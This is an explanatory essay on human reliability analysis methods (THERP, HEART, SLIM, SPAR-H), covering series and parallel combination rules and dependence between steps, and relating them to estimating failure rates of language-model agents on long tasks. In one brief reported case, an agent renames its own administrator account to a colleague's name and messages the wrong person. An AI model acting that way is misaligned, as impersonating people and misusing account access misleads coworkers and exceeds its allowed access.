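# Estimating failure step by step or as a whole: human reliability analysis and language-model agents

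## What is being estimated, and two ways to estimate it

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of identifying possible human errors in a system and estimating their probabilities. It began in the 1950s at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where researchers studied human error in aircraft weapons systems, and it took shape in the nuclear power industry in the 1970s and 1980s. Analysts now also apply it in aerospace, transport and oil drilling. *Crosswalk of Human Reliability Methods for Offshore Oil Incidents* (Boring, Park and Ulrich, 2019) puts the number of HRA methods at roughly 60. Most are used to estimate how likely a person or crew is to fail at a given action.

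Practitioners disagree about how to get that number. Some split the action into small steps, estimate each step and combine the results. Others rate the whole action at once. People now face the same choice when they estimate how often a language-model agent will fail at a long task. Such an agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions in a row.

### Why a risk model needs a number for the crew

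Engineers judge the safety of a nuclear plant partly by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In many of the accidents they consider, the operators have to act. Suppose that a cooling pump stops once in ten years, that the automatic backup fails to start one time in 100, and that the crew then has half an hour to start it by hand. To estimate how often damage occurs, engineers need the probability that the crew fails. The yearly frequency of damage is 0.1 × 0.01 × that probability, which comes to once in 10,000 years if the crew fails one time in ten, and once in 100,000 years if it fails one time in 100.

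That figure is a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task on one occasion. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts average performance at one error in 100 to one in 1,000 attempts, exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 or better, and poor performance at one in ten or worse. It adds that people are much less reliable than typical hardware, and cites a 1985 study for the commission that traced 50 to 70 percent of the risk at nuclear plants to human error. An analyst often begins by assuming a deliberately pessimistic HEP, such as 0.5. If even that hardly changes the plant's total risk, the action needs no closer study.

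The risk model represents the crew's failure as a human failure event (HFE). The commission (NRC) defines an HFE in its glossary of risk terms as a basic event in which a component, system or function fails or is unavailable because of human inaction or inappropriate action. Analysts don't divide a basic event further because the available data support no finer detail. An operator who turns the wrong switch and then turns it back has made an error, but no HFE has occurred because the system still does its job. Detecting and correcting an error before it makes the whole action fail is called recovery.

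An HFE is thus defined by its consequence for the plant and may contain any amount of human activity. Boring (2014), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Definitions of Human Failure Events in Human Reliability Analysis*, notes that nuclear analysts usually start from the hardware and work back to the human actions that could disable it, while analysts in the oil industry often start from a list of the operator's tasks and work forward. The two approaches do not always produce the same HFEs. A single interaction between crew and plant can include hundreds of subtasks, and Boring complains that a widely used industry procedure does not make clear whether to assign a probability to each subtask, to groups of subtasks or to the whole interaction, so analysts who follow it can arrive at many different HEPs.

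A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a condition, such as stress, poor procedures or a badly placed control, that raises or lowers the HEP for a task. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, uses the term "performance-influencing factor" for the same idea.

This matters to a plant's owner because the HEP is one of the factors multiplied together to estimate the plant's risk. For the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) examined how much the estimated frequency of core damage changes when the analyst uses a different HRA method for selected operator actions.

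### The agent counterpart

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page; software carries the action out and returns the result; the model chooses again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the whole sequence as

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T, x_T

where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is what the agent observes as a result. This sequence is the trajectory, or run. A step here means one action together with the observation that follows it.

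Whether the run succeeded depends on the final state, x_T. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing, gives the example of an agent that ends its run with a message that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. An agent's failed step corresponds roughly to an operator's error, and a failed run to an HFE. If an agent issues a malformed command, then notices and corrects it, the step has failed but the run may still succeed.

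There are also two ways to estimate an agent's failure probability. A per-step estimate computes it from the failure rates of the steps. A whole-trajectory estimate comes from running the agent many times on the complete task and counting the runs that fail. An HRA analyst who rates a whole action usually has to rely on judgment instead, because crews seldom face the emergency in question.

Steps are harder to define for an agent than for a crew with a written procedure. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. According to Wang and colleagues, no single step in this run is a familiar model error. An analyst could count one failed step, two, or more than eighty, and each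 count would give a different error rate per step.

The number of steps is not fixed either. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number a run actually takes, because repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into an eighty-step one. If the error rate is 0.01 per step and every step must succeed, the chance of failure is 18 percent over twenty steps and 55 percent over eighty. An analyst who takes the number of steps from observed runs is therefore using a figure that already reflects some of the agent's errors.

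### Two rules of combination

An event tree is a diagram of how a situation can develop. It starts from one event and forks wherever something can work or fail. The NRC illustrates it with a parachute jump. The jumper floats to the ground if the main parachute opens; otherwise the tree forks again at the reserve parachute, and only the path on which both fail ends in a casualty. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches, and the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

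In HRA the forks are human actions. Kelly and Boring give the example of a crew that must cut off the reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. The crew has to restore signal power (failure A), restore control power (failure B) and then close valve 1 (failure C) or, if that fails, valve 2 (failure D). Lowercase letters stand for success, so the three paths to failure are A, aB and abCD. Kelly and Boring give A, B and C a probability of 0.01 each and D a probability of 0.5. The paths have probabilities of 0.01, 0.0099 and 0.0049, which add up to a total failure probability of 0.0248.

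Both rules of combination are at work in this small tree. The crew must restore signal power *and* control power, so one failure is enough to spoil the action. Where every step must succeed, and the steps are independent,

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

with eᵢ the failure probability of step i. This is the series rule, and under it failure grows with the number of steps. A success rate of 0.99 per step sounds good, but over 10 steps it means a 10 percent chance of failure, at 69 steps the chance of success falls below one half, and at 100 steps failure stands at 63 percent. For short tasks analysts often just add the error probabilities, as Kelly and Boring do to get 0.025 for their crew. The shortcut breaks down on long ones: at 69 steps it gives 0.69 in place of 0.50, and beyond 100 steps it exceeds one.

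The valves follow the other rule, called the parallel rule. Closing either valve is enough, so the crew fails here only if it misses both, and the probabilities multiply: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Under this rule, each additional safeguard makes failure less likely. The rule also covers recovery. If an operator slips once in 100 steps and a second person overlooks one slip in ten, an uncorrected slip occurs once in 1,000 steps. Over 69 steps, the chance of failure drops from 50 percent to under 7 percent. If the checks in a task are real, a calculation that multiplies step successes without counting them will therefore greatly overestimate the chance of failure.

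### What dependence does to each rule

Both calculations go wrong if the steps are not independent. Dependence is the degree to which failure or success at one step changes the probability of failure at another. It is positive when failures tend to come together, as when a tired operator makes several mistakes on the same shift. Take two steps that each fail with probability e, and let c be the covariance of their failures: the amount by which the probability that both fail exceeds e². Then

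P(both fail) = e² + c

P(both succeed) = 1 − 2e + P(both fail) = (1 − e)² + c

The same c appears in both lines. Positive dependence makes it more likely that both steps succeed, so where both are necessary the independent calculation is too pessimistic. It also makes it more likely that both fail, so where one step is the safeguard for the other the independent calculation is too optimistic. For e = 0.01 the figures are:

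| Chance that the second step fails, given that the first has failed | Failure when both steps must succeed | Failure when only a double failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0150 | 0.0050 |
| 1 (complete dependence) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With two steps, ignoring dependence overstates the probability of failure by at most a factor of two when both steps must succeed, but understates it by a factor of up to 100 when the second step is a safeguard. This is probably why Kelly and Boring give valve 2 a failure probability of 0.5, since a crew that has missed the first valve is quite likely to miss the second. If they had used 0.01 again, the estimated probability of missing both would have been fifty times smaller. The overstatement can be much larger in a long series. For 69 steps, the failure probability is 0.50 if the steps are independent, but still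 0.01 under complete dependence, because either every step succeeds or every step fails.

(Negative dependence reverses all of this. An operator who slips once and is careful for the next hour has errors more spread out than chance would make them.)

The series rule is exact, however the steps depend on one another, if the probabilities multiplied are those of each step succeeding *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. But people usually have only an average error rate per step, taken over good and bad runs alike. If a run that has gone well so far is more likely than average to succeed at the next step, using the average rates understates the chance that the whole run succeeds.

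Attempts can be dependent even when none of them influences another. Anthropic's guide applies both rules to repeated runs: an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts will succeed three times out of three in about 42 percent of cases and, by the parallel rule, at least once in 98 percent. The guide also notes that success rates differ between tasks, perhaps 90 percent on one and 50 percent on another. Treating attempts as independent at the average rate of 70 percent gives a 34 percent chance of three successes in a row and a 97 percent chance of at least one. Calculating each task separately and then averaging the results gives 43 and 94 percent. Mixing an easy task with a hard one therefore makes the independent calculation too low for three successes and too high for at least one.

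### Two things called decomposition

"Decomposition" has two meanings in this literature. An analyst can split the action into steps. In Kelly and Boring's example, "turn it off" becomes identify the switch, turn it to the off position, and verify that the green light has gone out. Or an analyst can leave the action whole and split the causes of failure into factors such as stress, training and time, then calculate the HEP from a value assigned to each factor. Only the split into steps uses the series and parallel rules.

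The best-known classification of HRA methods runs the two together. Boring, Gertman and colleagues (2005), in *Human reliability analysis in the U.S. nuclear power industry*, call a method "atomistic" if it rests on the notion that "events and their causes can be decomposed and individually quantified", and "holistic" if it typically quantifies the entire event as an indivisible whole. They count four methods as atomistic: THERP, the oldest method; ASEP, a simplified THERP; SLIM-MAUD; and SPAR-H. ATHEANA is their example of a holistic one. Seen by what each method splits, the atomistic group is a mixed one:

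| Method | Splits the action into steps | Splits the causes into factors | Class in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Yes, down to single operations | Partly, to adjust the steps' HEPs | Atomistic |
| SLIM-MAUD | Not necessarily; it can rate a whole task | Yes, by rating and weighting them | Atomistic |
| SPAR-H | Only into diagnosis and action | Yes, as multipliers | Atomistic |
| ATHEANA | No, experts judge the whole event | No fixed scheme | Holistic |

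SPAR-H shows the difficulty best. It starts from a human error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for acting on it, adds the two if the event involves both, and multiplies by values for eight performance shaping factors. Boring finds that it gives no explicit guidance on dividing a task further. A five-step task and a fifty-step task would both start from 0.011 if each involved diagnosis and action.

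The labels have changed over time, even in the same researcher's work. In their 2009 course, Kelly and Boring still class SPAR-H as atomistic, but they list THERP and another method, HEART, as holistic because both match the task at hand to the most similar task in a table. They add that the two are hybrids, since PSFs modify the matched value. Ten years later, Boring, Park and Ulrich sort the methods into four groups by where the number comes from (scenario matching, decision trees, PSF adjustment and expert estimation) and reserve "holistic" for expert methods that do not specify how to split up the *factors*. *A Comparison of Two Cognition-driven Human Reliability Analysis Processes* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2014) proposes another taxonomy, based on how a method determines its basic probability.

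These schemes are all valid but serve different purposes. For a long task, whether performed by a human or an agent, the relevant distinction is whether the analyst splits it into steps. Decomposition therefore means here estimating an action's failure probability by combining estimates for its subtasks, and holistic quantification means assigning one probability to the whole action without summing over subtasks. By these definitions, THERP is a decomposition method. SLIM is holistic when an analyst applies it to a whole task, however many factors it weighs, and SPAR-H is very nearly holistic. If SPAR-H predicts crews' failures well, that is evidence for its factors, but almost no evidence about whether multiplying along the steps works.

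## The case for decomposition: THERP

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the standard example of decomposition. The analyst splits an operator's action into single operations, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts these probabilities for conditions at the plant, and combines them using the series and parallel rules.

### From weapons assembly to nuclear plants

Alan Swain of Sandia presented an early version of THERP at a meeting of the Human Factors Society in November 1962, and a Sandia monograph followed in 1963. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) recounts this history, partly from interviews with Swain. Through the 1960s Swain and his colleagues collected error rates in a data bank, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. By 1967, according to Kelly and Boring, HRA could also account for dependence between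 tasks or between operators. In 1969 Swain discussed with Jens Rasmussen of the Risø laboratory in Denmark whether the technique would suit nuclear power, and by 1975 he had applied it in the *Reactor Safety Study*, a US government assessment of accident risks at nuclear plants.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made operators' errors a public concern. In 1980, Swain and H. E. Guttmann circulated a draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and Sandia National Laboratories issued the final version in 1983 as NUREG/CR-1278. Boring regards every later HRA method as either a refinement of THERP or an attempt to fix its perceived faults.

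The handbook is long, and analysts often learn the method from its companion, Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), which applies every stage to one accident.

### Splitting the action

The work begins with a task analysis. The analyst visits the plant and talks through the procedure with an operator until he or she could carry it out, or at least follow everything the operator does. This includes learning what the procedure's words mean at that plant. In Bell and Swain's example, "verify" meant that the operator should check a valve and move it if it was in the wrong position.

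The analyst then breaks the procedure into units of behavior and lists the likely errors for each. These may be errors of omission, in which the operator skips a step, or errors of commission, in which the operator does a step wrongly, such as by misreading a meter or turning the wrong switch. The analyst can leave out errors that the equipment makes very unlikely, such as picking the wrong valve in a stairwell that contains only one. The analyst usually notes that an operator may turn a wrong switch without trying to predict which one.

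Bell and Swain define a task partly by what the operator sees as a unit. One item in their procedure covers ten valves in and around the pump rooms. The operators regarded all ten as a single job, so Bell and Swain entered one probability of forgetting it, 0.01. If they had treated the valves as ten independent tasks, the chance of forgetting at least one would have been almost 0.10.

Take a simpler action. During normal operation, an operator has to switch a pump's water supply from one tank to another. The operator must

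1. read the level in the new tank on a meter with a needle;
2. open the new tank's valve, whose switch sits among similar switches that differ only in their labels;
3. close the old tank's valve, whose switch belongs to a clearly marked group.

The analyst draws these steps as an event tree, with success on the left of each fork and failure on the right. An error at any step makes this action fail, so each failure branch ends there, and any further steps branch only from success. The finished tree has one successful end and three failed ones. Each probability after the first fork is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

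### Numbers for the steps

Each error now needs a nominal HEP, which the analyst takes from the handbook's tables. It holds for ordinary conditions: the plant is running normally, stress is at its optimal level, nobody has to wear protective clothing, and the staff have at least six months' experience in their jobs. The tables, as Bell and Swain use them, give 0.003 for misreading the meter, 0.003 for choosing the wrong switch among similar ones, and 0.001 for choosing the wrong switch in a clearly marked group. For the tank operator,

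P(failure) = 1 − 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.999 = 0.0070

This total depends heavily on which errors the analyst lists. Turning a switch the wrong way hardly matters, because it has a probability of only 0.0001. But the handbook's probability for skipping the whole item is 0.01 in a long procedure without boxes to tick, and including it would raise the total to 0.017. The calculation above therefore applies to an operator who has already started on the item.

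Each nominal HEP also has an error factor, which is 3 for all three steps here. Dividing and multiplying the HEP by this factor gives a range meant to cover the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the range for an HEP of 0.003 is 0.001 to 0.009. The tank operator's probability of failure is 0.0023 if every step is at its lower bound and 0.021 if every step is at its upper bound. Bell and Swain warn that these bounds come from judgment and are not statistical confidence limits.

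The analyst then adjusts the HEPs for performance shaping factors. If the labels at a plant are unusually poor, the analyst moves the HEP toward its upper bound. For experienced staff under moderately high stress, the analyst doubles the HEP of a step-by-step task, such as turning a switch, and multiplies it by five for a dynamic task, in which the operator has to make decisions or keep track of several things at once. If the tank operator had to perform the same three steps in an emergency, doubling each HEP would bring the total to 0.014. Protective clothing doubles an HEP again, though Bell and Swain concede that an analyst might find two doublings in a row unreasonably pessimistic.

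### Dependence and recovery

Suppose a second person independently checks each of the tank operator's steps and misses one error in ten. By the parallel rule, only a tenth of the errors remain, so the probability of failure drops from 0.0070 to 0.0007.

A colleague who has stood beside the operator all morning and trusts him may be less independent. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails given that the first has failed. In these formulas, N is the probability that the second person would fail if working independently, which is 0.1 here.

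| Dependence | Formula | The check misses an error | The action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0010 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0016 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0038 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0070 |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of complete and zero dependence. At high dependence the weights are equal, as if the checker went along with the operator half of the time and worked independently the other half. The weight on complete dependence is one seventh at moderate dependence and one twentieth at low dependence. So however careful the checker is, a highly dependent check can at best halve the probability of an uncorrected error, and a check with low dependence can reduce it at most twentyfold. When N is 0.01 or less, Bell and Swain let the analyst skip the formulas and use 0.05 for low dependence, 0.15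 for moderate and 0.5 for high.

The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgment, and Bell and Swain say there are "no cut-and-dried rules" for doing so. Zero and complete dependence are fairly easy to recognize. For anything in between, the analyst decides which of the two the situation resembles more, and chooses "moderate" if it is not clearly closer to either. The model covers only positive dependence.

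The same formulas apply to two steps performed by one operator. In *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (2014), Boring and Joe point out that Swain and Guttmann meant them for closely related subtasks within a single action. Analysts now use them almost exclusively between HFEs, which Boring and Joe call a widespread misapplication.

Recovery factors include a second person, an alarm, and a later inspection. Bell and Swain advise leaving most recovery out of the first calculation, because it can only lower the probability of failure. If the action matters little to the plant's risk even without recovery, the analyst can stop there. Otherwise, the analyst adds recovery factors a few at a time, each on the branch of the error it can catch, until the action stops being important or no factors are left to add.

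### A leak worked through

Bell and Swain analyze a small leak of reactor coolant, about an hour after it starts. They assume the crew has already diagnosed the leak correctly. Two operators are responsible for the control room while a third changes valves elsewhere in the plant. The task analysis for the control-room operators lists 27 possible errors.

One of these is misreading a graph of the safe combinations of pressure and temperature. The nominal HEP is 0.01, but it rises to 0.05 because monitoring the reactor is a dynamic task and the crew is under stress. The second operator spends most of his time on the telephone to the third, so Bell and Swain judge that he would notice about half of the first operator's mistakes. They therefore assign high dependence, which means that if the first operator misreads the graph, the second misses the error with probability (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525.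 The probability that the first makes the error and the second misses it is 0.05 × 0.525 = 0.026.

The engineers who model the plant then decide which of the 27 errors would make the system fail, and they rule out 16. Two more go to a separate study because they relate to the Three Mile Island accident. The probabilities of the failure paths for the remaining nine errors sum to 0.082.

One of the nine is forgetting to respond when a water tank runs low. An alarm sounds at that point, and Bell and Swain add it as a recovery factor. They assume that ten alarms are going off at once, and the handbook's probability of missing any particular one is then 0.05. Including the alarm lowers the total to 0.073.

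The judgment about the second operator affects the estimate far more than the alarm does. Before accounting for the alarm, the combined probability of Bell and Swain's nine errors would have been about 0.005 if they had treated him as independent, and 0.15 if they had assumed he would catch nothing. The estimate can therefore vary thirtyfold without changing any entry from the handbook's error tables.

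### Why split the action at all

Defenders of the method start by observing that people do the same small things in many different jobs. Crews seldom face a severe accident, but people read meters and turn switches all day. Bell and Swain argue that a task elsewhere in industry may involve the same cues and responses as one in a nuclear plant and differ in little more than the name of the facility. The behavior has to be similar, even if the equipment is not. In their own example, they cover all 27 errors with nine table entries and use the entry for skipping a step six times. Analysts can also reuse whole pieces of an analysis. If one procedure governs how a plant puts equipment back into service after maintenance, the analyst can study it once and apply the result wherever the procedure applies, provided he can show that the situations are identical.

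The argument depends on the quality of the data, and Swain was open about its limits. He and Bell wrote that most of the handbook's HEPs were extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants and that nobody had validated the models "in the strictest sense". They told analysts to use better figures if they could find any. Some 25 years later, Swain told Boring that he was disappointed by the failure to gather more hard data and that his tables were "not written in stone". An analyst who applies a factory figure for meter reading to a reactor accident is relying on a stress multiplier to account for the difference in conditions.

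Splitting the action also helps engineers see what to fix. In the leak example, misreading the pressure chart and misreading the graph together account for more than half of the 0.073. Bell and Swain calculate that replacing the chart recorder with a digital meter would lower the total to 0.060, a clearer graph would lower it to 0.055, and both changes would lower it to 0.042. Nobody could have calculated these reductions from a single figure for the whole action. The second stated purpose of the 1983 handbook was to help users recognize equipment and procedures that make errors more likely. In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann had described their probabilities as adequate for judging the relative merits of different arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants", which is a weaker claim than saying the absolute figures are right.

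Even the relative merits can depend on a judgment, though. The two reading errors stand out largely because Bell and Swain classed monitoring as dynamic and multiplied its HEPs by five. If they had used the multiplier of two for step-by-step tasks, the HEP would have been 0.006 for misreading the chart and 0.010 for misreading the graph, the same as for each of the three omissions in the calculation, and an engineer might have spent the money on a checklist instead.

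A third advantage is that decomposition lets analysts pair each error with the recovery that could correct it. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* that analysts need this pairing and easily lose it when they handle recovery at the level of the HFE, as they have increasingly done since THERP. In the leak example, the low-tank alarm helps an operator who has forgotten the tank but not one who has misread the pressure. Applying the alarm only to the forgotten-tank branch lowers the total from 0.082 to 0.073. An analyst who had only the total, and multiplied it by the 0.05 chance of missing the alarm, would get 0.004.

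Bell and Swain also ask the analyst to record the table and item number behind every HEP, and the reason for any change to it, so that someone else can reconstruct the reasoning. The HEP alone would not identify its source, because many entries in the tables have the same value. A reviewer who disagrees with one judgment, such as the one about the operator on the telephone, can change it and rerun the calculation. A human error that the analyst never listed is harder for a reviewer to spot.

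Boring and colleagues go further and propose that the task, rather than the HFE, should be the basic unit of HRA. They write that human error always happens at the level of the task, whereas the hardware determines the boundaries of an HFE. Industries such as US oil production often have no probabilistic risk assessment to supply HFEs. A computer simulation of a crew also has to proceed step by step, because each action depends on the state of the plant at that moment.

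Their own simulation of a power failure at a nuclear plant raises a difficulty, however. It produces an HEP for each of more than fifty procedure steps, which are divided between two HFEs. To get one figure for each HFE, Boring and colleagues try the highest step HEP, the median and the mean, and they prefer the median or mean except for rough screening. For the first HFE, with about 25 steps, the mean is 0.0028. The series rule would give 0.067 if the steps were independent, which is 24 times as much. Boring and colleagues want figures comparable to those that analysts already assign to whole HFEs, and they worry that the available corrections for dependence would inflate the result. But the mean is the chance of an error at a typical step. It is close to the chance that the whole action fails only if the steps nearly always fail together or the crew recovers from nearly all of its errors,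 and their calculation establishes neither. The paper makes a good case for studying tasks, but it doesn't show how to turn step HEPs into the probability that a risk model needs.

### Is THERP out of date?

At a panel discussion for THERP's sixtieth anniversary, Jeffrey Julius of the consulting firm Jensen Hughes reviewed the usual criticisms of the method. His slides, *Diamond Anniversary of THERP* (Julius, 2022), respond to the complaint about its age by saying that "old" does not mean "dead". A users' group at the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, trains analysts in THERP and has adapted it for fires, earthquakes and portable emergency equipment. Julius considers the task analysis sound and says the method works well for operating plants. He bases this on experience, which is weaker evidence than comparing predictions with what crews do.

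He also concedes that parts of the method are outdated, that some jobs, such as installing drain plugs, have no data, and that there is an unresolved problem with how analysts decompose the execution of a task. New reactors with digital controls and computer-based procedures will need new error rates. Boring and Joe see a related problem with the size of the steps. They consider it insufficient to define an HFE by simple manual tasks alone. The first HRA methods worked at the level of flipping a switch, but a single interaction with a modern control system can involve much more thinking.

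Julius also criticizes THERP for using stress as its only performance shaping factor. This is unfair, because the handbook's tables already give different HEPs for different kinds of display, for good and bad layouts, and for procedures with and without boxes to tick. An analyst accounts for these conditions by choosing the right entry. Julius grants that stress is difficult to measure and to relate to the factors in other methods.

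The most serious charge is that THERP has no model of how operators think. In reply, Boring says that the handbook does discuss cognition, the context of errors and errors of commission, and that later methods grew out of those discussions. Julius agrees with the critics. Bell and Swain acknowledged the gap in 1983. They wrote that most of the tabulated HEPs apply to people following rules, and that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. Their estimate of 0.082 for the leak leaves out the chance that the crew misunderstands what is happening, because they assumed a correct diagnosis.

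When an analyst does need a probability for diagnosis, the handbook has a separate model. It gives the probability that the crew has still not recognized and diagnosed the problem, as a function of the time since the first clear sign of it. Julius calls this kind of time curve "wildly speculative" and notes that this is acknowledged in the method's own documentation. The model doesn't divide diagnosis into subtasks, and it treats everyone in the control room as a single unit, so Swain and Guttmann themselves assigned one probability to the whole task.

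## The case for rating the whole action: HEART, SLIM and ATHEANA

Swain and Guttmann did not split diagnosis into steps, and critics of decomposition object to splitting the actions that follow it as well. They argue that people act to reach a goal in a situation they have had to interpret, and that the parts of such an action do not fail separately the way pumps and valves do.

Ed Dougherty, a risk analyst at the US contractor SAIC, called in 1990 for a second generation of HRA methods. In *Context and human reliability analysis*, Dougherty (1993) describes THERP, a first-generation method, as resting on a nearly one-to-one match between the ordered actions in a procedure and the reliability of the person performing them. He doubts that match, because putting steps in a sensible order helps people write and learn a procedure but may have little to do with how reliably they carry it out.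 He also complains that there is "no objective 'stopping rule' for the reduction process". An analyst can split "close the valve" into finding the switch, reading its label and turning it, and then split each of those, without ever reaching a unit that clearly has its own error rate.

Erik Hollnagel, who published the method CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) in 1998, traces the mistake to the field's origins. Engineers added HRA to probabilistic risk assessment to cover failures caused by people, so they modeled people the way they modeled equipment. But Hollnagel (2005) writes in *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* that "human and technological functions cannot be decomposed in the same manner". A bearing is the same whatever the pump is for, but what an operator already believes about the plant affects whether he reads a gauge and how carefully. Hollnagel concludes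 that analysts should study how the context varies rather than look for the HEP.

Dougherty's example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators lost the normal means of cooling the reactor in 1985. Their procedure called for a drastic backup measure that no plant had ever used. They held off because they expected another plan to work, and it did. The NRC shut the plant for 14 months over the violation, and the owner later rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. An analyst who scored the procedure step by step would have recorded an omission at the critical point, even though the action succeeded.

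Both critics kept a role for decomposition. Dougherty accepts that an analyst in a nuclear plant must study the procedures, and he would leave slips such as working on the wrong piece of equipment to THERP. He dismisses methods that derive an HEP from the available time alone, because they involve almost no analysis, and he thinks SLIM has many technical problems. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, a review for NASA by Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), describes two versions of Hollnagel's own method. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine conditions and reads off a range for the whole task. The range for a crew in the best control of events runs from 0.000005 to 0.01, which is useful only for screening. For a finer estimate, the analyst splits the task into subtasks, including mental ones, assigns each a basic HEP, such as 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis or 0.0005 for acting on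 the wrong object, and calculates the task's HEP from those.

### HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams introduced in 1985, is the simplest way to rate a whole action. British nuclear plants adopted it for several risk assessments in the early 1990s. The analyst picks, from nine generic task types, the one that best matches the action. Each type has a nominal HEP, which applies in perfect conditions, and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Five of the nine are:

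| Type | Description, shortened | Nominal HEP | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Put a system into a new state in one go, unsupervised and with no procedure to follow | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| C | Difficult task that takes a lot of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| E | Routine, highly practiced, rapid task requiring little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
| F | Shift a system to a new state following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
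| G | Completely familiar task that expert staff perform several times an hour, with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |

Types B and F can describe the same movements of the same switches. Procedures, supervision and checking account for the nearly ninetyfold difference between their failure probabilities.

The analyst then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions, which is HEART's term for performance shaping factors. Each has a maximum effect: 17 for an unfamiliar situation, 11 for a shortage of time, 3 for inexperience, and only 1.02 for age. For each condition that applies, the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates

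HEP = nominal HEP × [(effect₁ − 1) × proportion₁ + 1] × [(effect₂ − 1) × proportion₂ + 1] × …

The operator's task of switching a pump's supply from one tank to another looks like type F, so the nominal HEP is 0.003. If time is slightly short, the analyst might set the proportion at 0.1. The multiplier is then (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2, and the HEP is 0.006.

The next table compares this with the THERP figures for the same operator, and with figures from NARA, a 2005 revision of HEART for nuclear plants. NARA has a task type for reconfiguring a system from the main control room using procedures and with feedback. The "under pressure" column doubles the THERP HEPs for stress and adjusts the other two for the slight shortage of time.

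| Method | Ordinary conditions | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| THERP, nobody checking | 0.0070 | 0.014 |
| HEART, type F | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| NARA | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Part of the gap between THERP and HEART comes from checking. HEART's type F includes "some checking", whereas the THERP figure of 0.0070 assumes none. If a second person caught 57 percent of the operator's errors, the THERP figure would drop to 0.003, matching HEART's. THERP's formulas give roughly that catch rate for a checker whose dependence on the operator is between moderate and high. However, the THERP figure also excludes the chance that the operator skips the whole item, which an analyst using type F would normally count as a failure to shift the system. Including that chance would widen the gap.

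The length of the job affects the estimate in THERP but not in HEART. For ten such switchovers in a row, the series rule gives a failure probability of about 0.068. A HEART analyst who treated all thirty steps as one type F task would still start from 0.003. An analyst who treated them as ten tasks would be decomposing the job, and HEART has no rule for choosing between these two approaches.

The analyst's other choices can move the result just as far. If the analyst classes the switchover as a routine, rapid task (type E), the nominal HEP is 0.02. If the proportion for time shortage is 0.5, the multiplier is 6 and the type F estimate rises to 0.018. The formula also multiplies the conditions as if they acted independently, although hurry and unfamiliarity surely overlap. At full strength, those two raise the type F estimate to 0.56. Adding a third condition, that the operator has no obvious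 way to reverse a mistake (a factor of 8), raises it to 4.5, which is impossible for a probability.

An analyst using HEART still has to examine the steps of a task. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* lists task analysis as the first stage. The analyst studies the steps to decide which type the whole task belongs to, and doesn't add up their error rates.

### SLIM

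The Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), developed in the 1980s with NRC sponsorship, uses structured expert judgment instead of a table of tasks. A group of experts chooses the PSFs that matter for the action, gives them weights that add up to one, and rates the action on each PSF. The index is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose that the experts consider three factors for the tank operator, each rated from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They give the labels on the switches a weight of 0.5 and a rating of 40, the available time a weight of 0.3 and a rating of 80, and the procedure a weight of 0.2 and a rating of 70. The index is 20 + 24 + 14 = 58. To turn this into a probability they use

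log P = a × index + b

and find a and b from two reference tasks with known failure probabilities. If a task with an index of 30 fails one time in ten and a task with an index of 80 fails one time in 1,000, then a is −0.04 and b is 0.2 (with logarithms to base ten). For an index of 58, log P is −2.12, so the operator fails with a probability of 0.0076.

Here P is the probability of failure. Chandler and colleagues write the equation with the probability of success instead. With the same ratings and reference tasks, their version gives a failure probability of 0.046, six times as high. Both versions fit the two reference tasks exactly and differ only in how they interpolate between them. Chandler and colleagues note that several researchers have questioned whether the relation is logarithmic.

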